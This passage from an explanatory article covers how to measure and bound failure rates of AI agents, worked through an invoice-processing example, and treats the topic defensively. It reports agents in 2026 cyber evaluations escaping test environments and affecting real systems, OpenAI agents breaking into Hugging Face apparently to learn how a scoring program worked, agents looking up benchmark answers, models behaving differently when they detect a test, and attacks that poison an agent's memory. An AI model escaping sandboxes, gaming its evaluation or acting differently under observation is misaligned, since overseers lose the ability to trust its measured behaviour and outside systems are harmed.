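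The average can also hide a weakness. An agent with 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 0.6 for robustness gets the same 0.8 as one with 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, although the first may fail when a customer phrases a request differently. An agent that fails consistently can also score well, so a company cannot compare any value of the score with its threshold, p\*.

The score also depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers intended it to be independent. Its predictability part is one minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. An agent that states its average success rate as its confidence on every task, and so can't tell its successes from its failures, gets 0.76 on this part if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time.

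Even the separate safety score can be the same for agents whose violations differ in important ways. The score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are, so severe violations on 1% of tasks and minor ones on 4% can both give 0.99. The individual metrics are more useful, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend looking at those that matter for the application. They present their results as a starting point because they tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety.

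### Failures above the level of the component

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Level | What fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical component | The model, data, retrieval or software | The agent misreads the amount |
| Operational loop | The cycle of observing, deciding and acting | It relies on an outdated note, or retries a payment without limit |
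| Agentic conduct | Staying within its authority | It pays a large invoice without the required approval |
| Network and governance | The arrangement of several agents, or the oversight of them | Another agent with the same model approves the error, and nobody is responsible for checking |

Testing the model on separate invoices covers only part of the first level, but serious incidents can involve all four. Pan and colleagues report that agents in cyber evaluations in 2026 found a way out of the test environment, continued past its intended limits and affected real systems, and that the incidents also revealed weak oversight by the people running the tests.

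Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. Separate software should enforce the limits, so the agent can't waive them. For the invoice agent, the payment program could refuse any payment above $5,000 that a clerk hasn't approved. The company can test that rule by requesting forbidden payments, which is far easier than estimating how often the agent would request one.

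### Attackers choose the inputs

A failure rate is an average over many inputs, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which the component fails, and switches to others when the company fixes the weakness. The operational profile of attacks is therefore too unstable for a sample of past attacks to be a good guide to future ones.

Suppose the reader misreads 0.3% of ordinary invoices. A fraudster finds a way to alter an invoice so that it looks normal to a person, but the reader returns the fraudster's account number half the time. The fraudster sends 20 of these a year, all for orders without an account number, so the check misses every error. Across all 6,020 invoices, p is still about 0.47%, well below the 0.9% threshold. But the company makes ten fraudulent payments, more than the six wrong payments it tolerates from all causes.

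The attacker has changed both the failure rate and the miss rate, and would probably also pick large invoices, which makes the average loss a poor guide. A simpler forgery could state the fraudster's account number openly. The model would read it correctly, so the resulting payment wouldn't count as a component failure.

A low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker who can try many times. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300.

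Agents create more opportunities for attack. Pan and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can influence an agent's later actions by planting false information in its memory or in the documents it retrieves. Behavior that is harmless in ordinary use can also help an attacker. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent skips an identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but someone who guessed a reference could avoid the check in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues did not include attacks in their own tests.

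The company needs a threat analysis covering who might attack, what they could gain and what they could change. It can then pay skilled testers to attack the whole system and record how much effort each success takes. If they find nothing, that shows only that those testers failed within their budget, and it doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. A limit that applies whatever the model returns gives stronger protection. For instance, the company could hold every payment to a new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

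### Models that behave differently under test

Every calculation of p assumes that the model fails as often on a given input in use as it did in the test. Ordinary software should meet this assumption if the configuration is the same. Some language models, however, can at least sometimes recognise signs that they are being tested. If this makes a model more careful or more obedient, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more trials will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

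A model can also get a good score without doing the task as intended. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents may look up a benchmark's answers online. In a more serious case, during the 2026 cyber evaluations, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

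Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. Pan and colleagues note that the testers in these cyber evaluations had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards. The results show what the agents could do, but not how often they would do it with the safeguards on.

The invoice company can reduce the problem by making the test the same as real use. It can run the model on live invoices while the clerks still make the payments, and keep the reference labels and scoring program where the model can't reach them. After release, its random checks may reveal a different failure rate. If the rate in the test was 0.3%, about four or five errors would be expected in 1,500 invoices. If a clerk finds 12, that is too many to be explained by chance. The mix of invoices might have changed, so the company should check that before suspecting that the model behaves differently than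 it did in the test.

In a narrow extraction task, the model has little to recognise or exploit. A replayed invoice looks the same as a live one, the model reads it in a fresh session, and a program compares the two values it returns with labels. The model has no tools to search for the answers or alter the score. An agent is often tested in a simulated business, where it could recognise the test from an empty inbox or an invented supplier, and it has many steps in which to investigate and adapt. The company therefore has much more reason to trust a measured failure rate for its invoice reader than for an agent that runs the whole accounts department.
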